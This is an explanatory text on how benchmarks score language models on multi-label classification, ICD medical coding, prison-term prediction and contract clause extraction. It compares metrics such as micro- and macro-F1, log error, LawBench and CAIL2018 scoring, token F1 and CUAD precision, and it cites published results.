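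A chat model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes probabilities for all possible next tokens, and these must add up to 1. Even if theft and forgery both certainly apply in Chen's case, they have to share that total at the first step. After writing "theft", the model adds it to the text so far and computes new probabilities for the next token. It also has to determine when the list is complete.

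In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) examined these probabilities in Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The texts included tweets with 11 possible emotions and posts with six moral themes, and each prompt contained ten solved examples. At each step, the models tended to suppress all labels but one, which often had a probability near 1. Labels that a model wrote soon afterward often had a probability near zero. The effect was stronger in larger and fine-tuned models.

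When a model wrote a second label for a tweet, that label differed from the second most probable label at the first step 48% to 69% of the time, depending on the model. The probabilities looked similar before the last label and before earlier ones, so they gave little sign of when the model would stop. The first label was more accurate than the second.

Given these findings, it is hard to adjust a chat model's balance of precision and recall using the probabilities at the first step. Benchmark builders also have reason to choose solved examples carefully, because the Llama models gave several labels more often when more of the examples had several labels. Examples with unusually short answers could therefore cause omissions. However, the study covers only one family of models and mostly subjective labels, and newer models that reason before answering may behave differently.

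### One prompt or one question per label

A benchmark builder can avoid the list by asking a separate question for each label, such as "Does theft apply?" and "Does fraud apply?" Each answer then has its own probability, and the labels don't have to share space in one reply.

Ma and colleagues tried this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found no consistent advantage. Using separate questions instead of the ordinary list raised per-document F1 from 0.39 to 0.43 on a dataset of emotions but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.51 on the moral themes.

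*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of labelling Polish texts, including news and product reviews. The model either answered a separate yes/no question for each of 24 labels or gave all the labels in a single JSON answer. The labels were emotions and other qualities, such as "trustworthy" and "ironic". After fine-tuning, a one-billion-parameter Gemma model had a higher F1 with separate questions on 21 labels, mostly by small margins. The eight-billion-parameter PLLuM model did better with separate questions on 14 labels and with JSON on ten. Some of its losses with separate questions were large, such as a drop in F1 from 0.67 to 0.53 on "disgusting". Another small model could not produce reliable JSON, so the team could test it only with yes/no questions. Part of the benefit for weak models may therefore come from the simpler output format.

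Asking twenty-four questions about each text takes less computation if every prompt begins with the same instructions and text and ends with the label, because the computer can then process the shared part once and reuse the result. But the number of questions still grows with the number of labels, and some professional lists have tens of thousands.

### Medical coding

Hospitals translate each patient's record into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for billing and statistics. The current US version has more than 70,000 diagnosis codes. An inpatient case takes a professional coder about 30 minutes on average, according to *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025). The coder looks up terms in an alphabetical index, finds the most specific code in a hierarchical list, and checks the choice against 115 pages of guidelines. Sepsis alone appears in many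 places, with one code for sepsis caused by anthrax and another for sepsis that followed a medical procedure.

Most research uses MIMIC, a collection of records from a Boston hospital. Even this large collection covers only part of the classification. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026), which kept every label in its version of the data, counted 16,155 codes in 122,304 documents.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, ran a controlled comparison on hospital discharge summaries between small Qwen language models and PLM-ICD, a 2022 classifier that scores every code separately. They tested each system on the 50 most frequent codes and on a full list of every code with at least ten training examples. They tested the Qwen models first with prompting alone, then after fine-tuning on summaries with their correct codes, and finally after further training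 by reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model wrote eight answers for each summary, a program computed the F1 of each, and training made the better answers more likely. The team used per-document F1 as the reward because micro-F1 is computed over a whole test set and cannot score a single answer.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on the newer version of MIMIC. The Qwen model has four billion parameters, and its prompt contained three solved examples and a request to reason before answering.

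| | 50 codes: micro | 50 codes: macro | Full list: micro | Full list: macro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, prompted only | 11.7 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 73.0 | 70.3 | 52.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen, with reinforcement learning | 73.6 | 69.8 | 58.6 | 20.6 |
| PLM-ICD | 73.5 | 68.3 | 59.6 | 23.7 |

Prompting scored very low for several reasons. The model was small, it often broke the output format or invented codes, and the prompt did not list the permitted codes, even when there were only 50. Fine-tuning taught the model the format and the common codes as well as the task.

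Larger models do much better from memory. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models on 150 MIMIC summaries. Newer models have since surpassed the ones they tested. They chose the summaries to include enough rare codes and computed micro-F1 separately for rare codes (at most 100 training examples) and common codes (more than 1,000).

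| | Rare codes | Common codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.656 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, from memory | 0.182 | 0.498 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with search tools | 0.354 | 0.577 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in a fixed four-step procedure | 0.560 | 0.607 |

PLM-ICD was best on common codes and poor on rare ones, which it had seldom seen in training. Motzfeldt and colleagues' four-step procedure, modelled on the work of human coders, did far better on rare codes. An overall micro-F1 would hide this difference because it would mostly reflect the common codes.

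The procedure had a different weakness, because its search did not find codes that belong together. For example, a patient who breaks a wrist in a fall at home needs a code for the injury, one for the fall and one for the place. As a result, the procedure's micro-F1 was below 0.03 on a set of cases with injury and external-cause codes, while Claude with freely chosen searches scored between 0.28 and 0.36. A single average over all codes would not show either result.

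### What a shorter list does to the score

Limiting a test to the most frequent codes removes the hardest labels from both the model's answers and the gold answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, moving from the full list to 50 codes raised the best Qwen model's micro-F1 by 15 points and its macro-F1 by 49. Shortening the list can also change which system scores higher, so a hospital that relied on the shorter test could choose the wrong one. On the older version of MIMIC, the same Qwen model had a higher micro-F1 than PLM-ICD on 50 codes (73.6 to 68.1) but a lower one on the full list (56.5 to 59.7).

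A benchmark can also keep all the gold answers and remove only wrong options. *From Documents to Spans* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scored an eight-billion-parameter Llama model over the full classification of about 70,000 codes, then over only the roughly 1,000 codes that occur in the benchmark. On a set of outpatient notes, precision rose from 62.2% to 74.8% and F1 from 67.3 to 74.0, while recall stayed at 73.3%. The model found no more correct codes, and its precision rose because wrong codes outside the short list no longer counted against it. The short list comes from the answer key, which a hospital does not have before the coding is done.

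When Motzfeldt and colleagues gave their system about 1,000 candidates instead of 70,000, micro-F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.38 and macro-F1 from 0.14 to 0.24. They also tested the later steps of the procedure separately by mixing the correct codes with the most similar wrong ones. F1 fell as they added more wrong codes, even though every correct code remained among the candidates. Long lists therefore make the right codes harder to choose as well as harder to find.

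Even two "full" lists may not be comparable. *CoLa-ICD* (2026) reports a micro-F1 of 0.600 on a version of MIMIC with 26,096 codes, close to the best results in Wang and colleagues' table, but its macro-F1 is 0.108, about half of theirs. The systems differ, but Wang and colleagues had also removed codes with fewer than ten training examples. Macro-F1 would have given each of those rare codes the same weight as a common one, such as the code for high blood pressure.

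Scores also depend on how detailed the categories are. Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi (2025) tested 11 language models on 1,500 discharge summaries in *Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs*. For chronic ischaemic heart disease, F1 over all diagnoses was 46% when only the first three characters of a code had to match, and 30% when the whole code had to match.

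A short list of codes is reasonable if the job is narrow. *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Ortega, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) reports a micro-F1 of 0.866 for Spanish psychiatric diagnoses with 85 codes. The texts were descriptions of diagnoses, which are much easier to code than a long hospital record. The score is useful evidence for a psychiatric department with similar notes, but not for a general hospital.

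### Omissions, extra labels and serious mistakes

Unlike a single-label question, a multi-label test can show whether a model leaves out categories that apply or adds ones that don't. Reporting precision and recall separately shows which error is more common. On Zhang and colleagues' outpatient notes, PLM-ICD had a recall of 65.2% and a precision of only 12.5%, so it gave about eight codes for every correct one, and a billing department would have to delete most of them. The model may have learned to give long lists because most of its training data came from hospital discharge summaries.

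*SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of "select all that apply" questions, also compares the number of options a model chooses with the correct number. The average difference shows whether a model tends to choose too many or too few. Extra options on one question can cancel out missing options on another, so the benchmark also reports the average absolute difference.

Exact set match becomes too strict when sets are large. If a record needs 15 codes, a model that has an independent 90% chance of finding each one and never adds a wrong one will match the full set only 21% of the time. In Motzfeldt and colleagues' comparison, systems with micro-F1 scores from 0.27 to 0.48 all had exact match rates of 1% or 2%, so exact match barely distinguished them.

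Errors in the gold answers also lower the score. Hospital coders see the whole record, but models tested on MIMIC usually get only the discharge summary. Zhang and colleagues consider MIMIC's newer version unreliable as a benchmark because the available text does not support many of its codes. The scoring penalizes a model for correctly leaving out an unsupported code and rewards it for guessing that code from the patient's other conditions.

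None of the four metrics reflects how serious an error is. Suppose a patient's correct codes are for sepsis, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and a history of smoking. A model that misses only sepsis and a model that misses only the smoking history both have an F1 of 6/7 ≈ 0.86. Macro-F1 does not fix this because it gives extra weight to rare labels, which are not necessarily the important ones. A code that is wrong only in its last character also lowers the score as much as a code for an unrelated disease.

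Scores for individual labels are more informative. *ShifaMind* (2026) publishes them for a system that assigns common MIMIC codes. F1 ranged from 0.912 for a code about heart implants and grafts to 0.457 for a raised white blood cell count. A history of nicotine dependence scored only 0.545 despite appearing in 62,803 admissions, so even a large number of examples does not guarantee a good score. A hospital can use these scores to check the codes that matter most to it. A benchmark builder could instead weight each label, but someone would have to decide how many missed smoking histories are as bad as one missed case of sepsis. A billing office and an infection-control team would probably choose different numbers.

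## Regression: predicting a quantity

In a regression task, the answer is a number, and wrong answers can differ in how far off they are. The item specifies the quantity and the unit, such as a prison term in months. "Regression" also refers to a family of statistical methods, but a model can use any method to answer a regression item. The benchmark builder must choose how to measure the distance between the model's number and the gold answer, and this choice affects which model looks better.

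### Four measures of error

Absolute error is the size of the difference between the predicted and true values. Squared error is the square of that difference, and researchers usually report the square root of its mean (RMSE), which is in the original unit. Log error is the difference between the logarithms of the two values, so it depends on their ratio. Rank correlation compares only the order of the items. It is 1 if the model puts them in the right order and −1 if it reverses them.

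Suppose four defendants received prison terms of 6, 12, 36 and 120 months. The table compares four sets of predictions. The log error uses the natural logarithm of months + 1 because a term of zero has no logarithm.

| Predictions | Mean absolute error | RMSE | Mean log error | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 12, 36, 90 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 14, 20, 28, 112 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.39 | 1 |
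| 18, 36, 108, 360 | 87.0 | 126.0 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 12, 6, 36, 120 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.31 | 0.8 |

The first model makes one mistake of 30 months, and the second is 8 months off every time. Their absolute errors are nearly equal, but the second model has a lower RMSE because squaring gives a single large error much more weight than several small ones. The first has a much lower log error because its only mistake is on a long sentence. The third model predicts triple the length of every sentence and still has a perfect rank correlation. A court office could use it to sort cases by likely severity, but its numbers would be useless to a defendant. The fourth has the smallest absolute error and RMSE but the lowest rank correlation, because it swaps the order of the two shortest sentences.

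Log error also penalizes underestimates more than overestimates of the same size. If the true term is 12 months, a prediction of 18 has a log error of 0.38 and a prediction of 6 has one of 0.62, although both are six months off. A model that tends to predict terms that are too long therefore scores better than one that predicts terms too short by the same number of months.

### The prison-term score in CAIL2018

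The CAIL2018 competition, which supplied LawBench's criminal cases, used log error and then converted it into points. For a true term of t months and a prediction of p months, Zhong and colleagues define the difference as

d = |log(t + 1) − log(p + 1)|

A prediction earns 1 point if d is at most 0.2, and 0.8 points if d is at most 0.4. The points fall by 0.2 for each further 0.2 of d, and a prediction with d above 1 earns nothing. The final score is the average over all cases, times 100. The definition does not include the base of the logarithm, and the examples here use natural logarithms.

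If the true term is 12 months and the model predicts 24, then d = ln 25 − ln 13 = 0.65, and the prediction scores 0.4. If the true term is 120 months and the model predicts 144, d is 0.18, and the prediction gets full marks despite being two years too long. If the true term is 1 month and the model predicts 2, d is 0.41, and the prediction scores 0.6.

This is somewhat reasonable, because an extra month matters more to someone who expects to serve one month than to someone who expects to serve ten years. But the allowance for long terms is very generous. If the true term is 120 months, any prediction from 99 to 146 months earns full marks, and few lawyers would consider the two ends of that range, almost four years apart, equally good estimates.

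The score also ignores legal thresholds. Suppose a court may suspend a sentence only if it is three years or less. A model that predicts 37 months when the actual sentence is 35 still earns full marks, even though a lawyer relying on that prediction would tell the client there was no hope of avoiding prison. A lawyer would probably prefer a metric that first checked whether the prediction was on the correct side of the threshold, and then how close it was in months.

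Predicting prison terms was the hardest of the three CAIL2018 tasks. The published team scores range from 69.64 to 77.70, while micro-F1 on law articles and charges was above 0.93 for every team. Simple linear regression did poorly, so most teams divided the possible terms into intervals and trained a classifier to choose one. The choice of boundaries strongly affected the results. Many teams also extracted details such as the defendant's age and the amount of money involved, which greatly improved the predictions. Judges consider such details explicitly, but a classifier trained on the general wording of the facts can easily miss them.

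### LawBench's version of the score

LawBench keeps the log difference but drops the bands. Fei and colleagues describe their metric, normalised log distance, only in words, as the logarithm of the difference between the two answers, scaled to between 0 and 1. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, give the formula of the official scoring program. For a single case it is

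score = 1 − |log(t + 1) − log(p + 1)| / log 216

A reply in which the program finds no duration scores 0. The base of the logarithm makes no difference here because it cancels out.

Other researchers use the same name for different formulas, so scores are comparable only if the formulas match. *Agents on the Bench* (2024), which tests a system of cooperating language models on legal cases, divides the logarithm of the difference in months by the logarithm of the largest possible difference. With that formula, an error of 12 months counts the same for a one-year sentence as for a ten-year sentence, and a perfect prediction scores 0. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) lists another version, the plain average of the log differences, for which lower is also better.

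The table shows the CAIL2018 and LawBench scores for the same predictions, both on a scale of 0 to 100. Chen's case is the one with a true term of 14 months.

| True term (months) | Prediction (months) | CAIL2018 | LawBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 60 | 92 |
| 12 | 24 | 40 | 88 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| 14 | 15 | 100 | 99 |
| 14 | 40 | 0 | 81 |
| 120 | 144 | 100 | 97 |

LawBench's score is far more lenient because log 216 is a large divisor. A prediction of 40 months for Chen is almost three times the actual sentence and still scores 81. If the true term is 12 months, a model that predicts no prison time scores 52, and an overestimate would have to reach about 234 years to score zero.

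The way the program reads durations can affect the score more than the prediction does. According to Hu and colleagues, the program takes the first duration given in months and looks for years only if it finds none. It would therefore read "one year and two months" as 2 months, so this correct answer for Chen would score 70, less than the wrong answer of 40 months. LawBench's instructions require the term in months, so a model that follows them closely avoids the problem.

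### Why high scores can mean little

Here are the zero-shot results of the eight models in LawBench's main table, which date from 2023 and early 2024. The last column gives their accuracy on case analysis, a four-option multiple-choice task.

| Model | Prison term, article number only | Prison term, with article text | Case analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 82.62 | 81.91 | 48.60 |
| InternLM2 20B | 81.81 | 83.19 | 17.40 |
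| InternLM2 7B | 81.42 | 80.11 | 39.60 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 81.32 | 79.95 | 70.40 |
| Wisdom-Interrogatory | 80.36 | 81.10 | 15.40 |
| LexiLaw | 78.08 | 74.92 | 20.80 |
| Fuzi-Mingcha | 77.23 | 75.52 | 7.00 |
| StableBeluga2 | 76.06 | 65.35 | 34.40 |

Without the article text, all eight models score between 76 and 83 on prison terms, while their case analysis scores range from 7 to 70. Even a score of 80 on prison terms allows large errors. It corresponds to an average log difference of 1.08, so predictions are typically too high or too low by a factor of about 2.9, or somewhat less if some of the lost points come from unreadable replies.

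A narrow band of high scores can mean that all the models are good, or that the metric gives high scores to almost any reasonable number. A constant-guess baseline, the score of a program that gives the same answer for every case, helps distinguish these cases. It plays the same role as the classifier that always answers "fair". LawBench's main table doesn't include one. If every true term in a test were between four months and three years, a program that always answered 12 months would score at least 80.

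Dutch prison terms allow a rough estimate of how well a constant guess would score. *Investigating sentence severity with judicial open data* (2021) reports 14,406 terms with a mean of 24.8 months and a standard deviation of 36.0. Their logarithms look normally distributed, and an exactly log-normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has a median of about 14 months. If the terms followed that distribution, always guessing 14 months would score about 85 with LawBench's formula, more than any of the eight models scored on the Chinese cases, but only about 44 with CAIL2018's bands.

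A score of 80 on LawBench is not evidence of skill until someone computes the score of a constant guess on its own 500 cases, which would take a few lines of code. The models did not necessarily do worse than a constant guess, because Chinese prison sentences may vary more or less than Dutch ones. The inflated scale also affects a model's overall LawBench average, which weights the prison-term score the same as the score on any other task.

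The effect of the statute's text is also hard to interpret. Fei and colleagues added it to test whether models could use the law when given it, as in a system that looks up statutes. Six of the eight models did worse with it. Most of the drops are small, but StableBeluga2 lost almost 11 points. The text may have confused the models, or more of their replies may have been unreadable. An unreadable reply scores zero on that item, so about 14% more of them would explain StableBeluga2's entire drop. In long cases, some models may also not have received the full statute, because it came at the end of the prompt and the team cut off prompts longer than 2,048 tokens.

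Newer models tend to score somewhat higher, but not always. In Hu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.1 and GPT-5.1 88.3, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.5, below the 80.4 of Wisdom-Interrogatory, a small legal model from 2023. Claude was much better than Wisdom-Interrogatory at finding the applicable articles, with an F1 of 81.8 against 32.8. It also scored higher on prison terms in ChJGBench, another Chinese benchmark that uses a different metric (75.1 against 60.8). Hu and colleagues do not explain why Claude scored lower in their tests. The scoring program may have misread some of Claude's replies, so one would have to check them before concluding that Claude is worse at predicting sentences.

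### An amount of money marked right or wrong

In LawBench's third regression task, the model has to give the total amount of money involved in a crime. Under Chinese law, this amount affects the sentence for theft, fraud and bribery. Fei and colleagues score the task by accuracy, so an answer that is close but not correct gets no credit.

Exact scoring makes some sense here because the stolen goods in a case have one correct total, whereas two judges may reasonably choose different prison terms. Stanford AIMS Lab's database of item-level benchmark results lists the task as "crime-amount extraction" and groups it with the multiple-choice and classification tasks. The name fits when the total appears in the text, but in other cases the model has to add several amounts.

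Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't show how large an error is or what caused it. A model that adds five amounts and gets the last digit wrong receives the same zero as one that includes goods from an unrelated theft. LegalBench's tax task accepts any figure within 10% of the true amount, which allows for small slips but also gives full marks to a tax bill that is 9% too high.

LawBench's scoring program is also lenient in that it accepts an answer if any number in the reply is correct. Fei and colleagues chose this rule because models often write out the whole calculation. Suppose a thief takes a phone worth 1,800 yuan and 600 yuan in cash, so the correct total is 2,400. A model that writes "1,800 + 600 = 2,400" gets the point, even if it then adds "but the thief returned the cash, so the amount is 1,800" and ends with the wrong answer. A reply that copied every amount from the case would be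 marked correct whenever the total appeared in the text.

Despite these weaknesses, the task separates the models much better than predicting prison terms does. Zero-shot scores range from 17.4 for Wisdom-Interrogatory to 77.6 for GPT-4. With one solved example, Wisdom-Interrogatory rises to 40.4, which suggests that its zero-shot score was low partly because it failed to understand what to do or how to answer.

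Hu and colleagues scored LegalBench's tax task by mean squared log error. DeepSeek-R1 had an error of 0.25, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.99 and GPT-5.1 7.05. If all of GPT-5.1's answers were equally far off, each would be wrong by a factor of about 14, which is hard to believe of a model that does so well elsewhere. A few extreme failures are a more likely explanation. If the true tax is $10,000 and the program reads the answer as $1, the squared log error is 85. Eight such failures in 100 items would give an average of 6.8 even if the other 92 answers were perfect. Under the 10% rule, the same model would score 92%. Benchmark builders who use squared log error should therefore also report the median error or the share of answers within some tolerance.

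### How a language model produces a number

A chat model writes a number as it writes any other text, often digit by digit, and the number's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore has a probability distribution over numbers, but its answer contains only one number.

Ordinary training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the exact next token, regardless of how close the other digits are to the right one. It therefore does not teach the model that 13 is closer to 14 than 94 is. Fei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models*, give the example of a true value of 0.98. The answer 1.01 is off by only 0.03, but three of its four tokens are wrong. The answer 1.98 is off by 1.00, but only its first token is wrong, so the training loss can be lower for the worse answer. They added penalties for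 numerical distance to the training of several small models. The average error of one model, Yi-VL, in reading the time from pictures of clocks fell from 57 minutes to 27. On arithmetic the gains were small, and Llama 3 did not improve at all.

The way a program picks an answer from the distribution is a separate problem. Most systems choose the likeliest token at each step or sample at random. Neither method takes the metric into account. Suppose a model gives a 40% probability to a sentence of 12 months, 35% to 24 months and 25% to 36 months. The likeliest answer is 12, but there is a 60% chance that the sentence is at least twice as long. The mean is

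0.40 × 12 + 0.35 × 24 + 0.25 × 36 = 22.2 months

The table shows the average result of each answer if the model's probabilities are correct.

| Answer | Squared error | Absolute error | CAIL2018 score | LawBench score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 (likeliest) | 194.4 | 10.2 | 54 | 90.9 |
| 22.2 (mean) | 90.4 | 8.2 | 74 | 93.0 |
| 24 (median) | 93.6 | 7.8 | 71 | 93.3 |

The mean always gives the lowest expected squared error, and the median gives the lowest expected absolute error. The median is also best for LawBench's score, which uses the absolute difference between logarithms. *Prediction in logarithmic distance* (2017) shows that the best answer for squared log error comes from averaging the logarithms and converting the result back, which gives 20.1 months here. Two models that assign the same probabilities to the possible outcomes of a case can therefore get different scores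 just because they output different summaries of those probabilities.

Regression-aware inference, which Lukasik and colleagues proposed in 2024, chooses the answer with the lowest expected error on the metric in use. For squared error, that answer is the mean of the model's predicted distribution. A program can estimate the mean by asking the model the same question several times and averaging the answers, or by averaging a list of candidate numbers, each weighted by the probability the model assigns it. Both methods take more computing time than a single reply.

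*RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) compared this method with several others on six datasets, using four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were to rate the similarity of two sentences or the quality of a translation or computer code. The table gives averages over all datasets and models, with RMSE as a percentage of each dataset's range. Pearson correlation measures how closely the predictions and the gold answers follow a straight line.

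| Method | Pearson correlation (× 100) | RMSE (% of range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt without examples | 55.0 | 25.1 |
| Prompt with 128 examples | 52.3 | 22.2 |
| Mean of several answers, no training | 56.0 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuned, single written answer | 57.2 | 18.9 |
| Fine-tuned, mean of several answers | 61.8 | 17.9 |
| Fine-tuned to make the mean accurate | 66.1 | 15.7 |
| RELISH | 72.9 | 12.6 |

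Without training, taking the mean barely improved the correlation and slightly increased the error. This is expected, because the mean is the best answer only if the model's probabilities are roughly right. After fine-tuning, taking the mean improved both measures. Training the model specifically to make its mean accurate, a method Lukasik and colleagues published in 2025, helped more.

RELISH did best. It adds a small network that computes the number from the language model's internal representations of the text, instead of having the model write the number out. The language model itself stays unchanged. RELISH needs labelled training data and access to those internal representations, so a law firm that uses a hosted chat model could not add it. The datasets contain no legal or medical predictions, and the gains may differ there.

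The 128 examples reduced the RMSE but also reduced the correlation. They probably taught the models which part of the scale to use without helping them tell better items from worse ones. A benchmark that reported only one of these measures would make the examples look either helpful or harmful, depending on the measure.

### Measurements that give only a limit

All these metrics assume that the gold answer is a single number, which is often untrue in medical research. In drug-safety tests, laboratories measure a compound's IC50, the concentration at which it inhibits its target by half. If the highest concentration tested inhibits the target by less than half, the laboratory can report only that the IC50 is above that concentration. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses heart-safety data in which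 about a third of the labels are limits of this kind.

Researchers usually discard labels such as "above 30" or replace them with a single number, and both choices distort the task. If a benchmark builder records "above 30" as 30, a model that correctly predicts 200 gets a large error, while one that always answers 30 does well. Discarding these labels removes many of the compounds with a high IC50, so the test no longer covers the full range.

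Yan and colleagues instead train the model to give a high total probability to all the values that fit the label. This total is easy to compute because the model writes numbers digit by digit. Among three-digit numbers, for example, only those from 440 to 449 begin with 44, so their total probability is the probability that the model writes 44 first. For "above 440", a program goes through the digits of 440 and, at each position, adds the probability that the model matches the earlier digits and then writes a larger one. The method gave the observed drug measurements a higher likelihood than the alternatives did.

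A benchmark with access to the model's token probabilities can use the same total probability as a score. If it has only the written answer, it can check whether the number is above the limit but cannot measure how far off it is. LawBench has a similar difficulty with life imprisonment and the death penalty, which have no length in months. Fei and colleagues removed those cases, so the prison-term scores do not cover the most severe sentences.

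## Extraction: taking passages and fields from a document

A person can check an extracted answer against the document, but cannot check a predicted prison term this way. A scoring program still needs rules for answers with extra words, information that the document lacks, and lists in a different order from the gold answer. The choice of rules can change a score by tens of points.

Extraction takes three main forms. Marking a passage means returning the stretch of text that answers a question, such as the clause that limits a supplier's liability. Listing entities means returning every phrase that names a certain kind of thing, such as a victim or a stolen item in Chen's case. Filling a schema means supplying values for the fields of a template, which gives each field a name, a type and usually a description. A schema for Chen's case might have the fields "defendant", "sentence in months"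 and "stolen goods", where "stolen goods" is a list of records, each with an item and its value.

Filling a schema often changes the text slightly, for example when "14 months" becomes the number 14. The fields can hold categories and amounts as well as phrases, so no single metric suits all of them.

### Exact match, token F1 and soft F1

Exact match gives 1 point if the model's answer is identical to the gold answer and 0 otherwise, usually after a program has removed differences in punctuation and spacing. Token F1 gives partial credit by computing precision and recall from the tokens the two answers share, regardless of their order.

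One LawBench passage describes a loan of 50,000 yuan on 26 September 2014 and another loan on 13 November. Suppose the question asks for the date of the earlier loan. The gold answer, "26 September 2014", has three tokens if each word or number counts as one. A model replies "The loan was made on 26 September 2014", which has eight. Its precision is 3/8 = 0.375 and its recall is 3/3 = 1, so

F1 = 2 × 0.375 × 1 / (0.375 + 1) = 0.55

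The table compares this reply with some others.

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 September 2014 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The loan was made on 26 September 2014 | Yes | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2014-09-26 (read as one token) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 26 September 2015 | No | 0 | 0.67 |
| 13 November 2014 | No | 0 | 0.33 |

Token F1 measures shared wording, so it can score a date with the wrong year higher than the correct date in a full sentence, even though a single token can change the whole meaning of a date, a name or an amount. For dates, it is better to convert every answer to the same notation and then use exact match. Exact match works badly for long passages, where two careful annotators may choose different first and last words.

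Soft F1 extends token F1 to lists. Fei and colleagues use it because models often word a phrase differently from the gold answer. It computes F1 over phrases, but counts a rough match as a fraction of a hit, equal to its token F1. Suppose the gold list of stolen goods is "two mobile phones" and "a laptop", and the model lists "mobile phones" and "laptop". Exact matching would give no hits, but soft matching gives the phrases scores of 0.80 and 0.67, for a total of 1.47 hits out of 2 and a soft F1 of 0.73. If the model also lists the police identity card, which Chen did not steal, its soft F1 falls to 0.59.

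The partial credit does not reflect how important the missing words are. Leaving out "two" loses a fact but lowers the score by a fifth of a hit, less than the third deducted for leaving out "a", which loses no information.

### Short answers in LawBench

In LawBench's reading comprehension task, the model receives a court judgment, a question, and an instruction to answer as concisely as possible. The metric is token F1. Here are the results for five general-purpose models. (The legal model Fuzi-Mingcha scored 97.6, possibly because its training data included the test questions.)

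| Model | Zero-shot | One-shot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 66.5 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| StableBeluga2 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 47.2 | 61.6 |
| InternLM2 20B | 33.5 | 70.7 |

Fei and colleagues found both Qwen and GPT-4 reasonably good at answering the questions and attribute Qwen's lead to its shorter answers. Length alone could explain the gap. If every reply contains the full gold answer and is r times as long, token F1 is 2 / (1 + r). Qwen's score of 66.5 then corresponds to replies about twice as long as the gold answer, and GPT-4's 56.5 to replies about two and a half times as long. For a gold answer of six tokens, the two models' replies would differ by about three tokens.

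By the same formula, InternLM2 20B's scores correspond to replies five times as long as the gold answer when the model is given no solved example, and 1.8 times as long when it is given one. A single example is unlikely to teach a model to read judgments, so most of the 37-point gain probably came from shorter replies. The gain moved the model from last to second among these five, ahead of GPT-4.

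Wordy answers violated the instruction to be concise, but a lawyer who wants the date of a loan would hardly mind five extra words. Benchmark builders could report token recall alongside F1 to show whether a low score came from extra words or a wrong answer.

Extra content is more serious in the trigger-word task, where models list the words that signal an event, such as "seized" for a seizure of property. Qwen scored 43.3 to GPT-4's 65.1 because it often added irrelevant words. Someone building a database of events would have to delete each one. F1 falls in the same way for harmless padding and for false entries.

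Fei and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions from the reading task, so it does not test whether a model makes up an answer when the document has none.

### Finding clauses in contracts

Lawyers reviewing a contract often look for clauses that it doesn't contain. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) tests this work on 510 commercial contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training marked 13,101 clauses of 41 types, and three more annotators checked each mark. On average, clauses of any one type make up only about 0.25% of a contract. LegalBench takes its questions about single contract clauses from the same dataset.

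A passage counts as found if its Jaccard similarity to the gold passage is at least 0.5. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The full-sentence answer about the loan would not count, with a similarity of 3/8, but the date with the wrong year would, with 2/4. The rule works better for long clauses, but CUAD's types also include dates and party names.

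The main metric is precision at 80% recall. The models of 2021 gave each passage a confidence score, and precision is measured at the score threshold where the model has found 80% of the gold clauses. This suits contract review because a lawyer can discard an irrelevant passage in seconds but may never notice a clause the model missed. BERT-base, a model from 2018, had a precision of 8.2%, or about 11 irrelevant passages for each relevant one. DeBERTa-xlarge, from 2021, reached 44.0%, or about 1.3 irrelevant passages for each relevant one. At 90% recall, its precision fell to 17.8%, and the nine other models had a precision of zero.

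Precision also depends on what the program counts. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, ran an older RoBERTa classifier on the 102 test contracts, with thresholds that aimed for 90% recall. It returned 30,464 passages, of which 6,192, or 20.3%, matched a gold clause. By CUAD's definition, however, its precision was only 8.2%. Many of the matching passages were overlapping versions of the same clause, and CUAD counts each found clause once:

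precision = 2,172 clauses found / (2,172 + 24,272 unmatched passages) = 8.2%

The 20.3% figure reflects what a lawyer would see when reading the output. The 8.2% figure measures the number of different clauses found against the amount of irrelevant text.

Tekin's classifier also returned at least one passage for 45.4% of the questions about absent clauses, and these questions accounted for 64% of its output. For source code escrow clauses, it returned nothing, so it had no false alarms but missed all five gold passages.

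### Clauses that are absent

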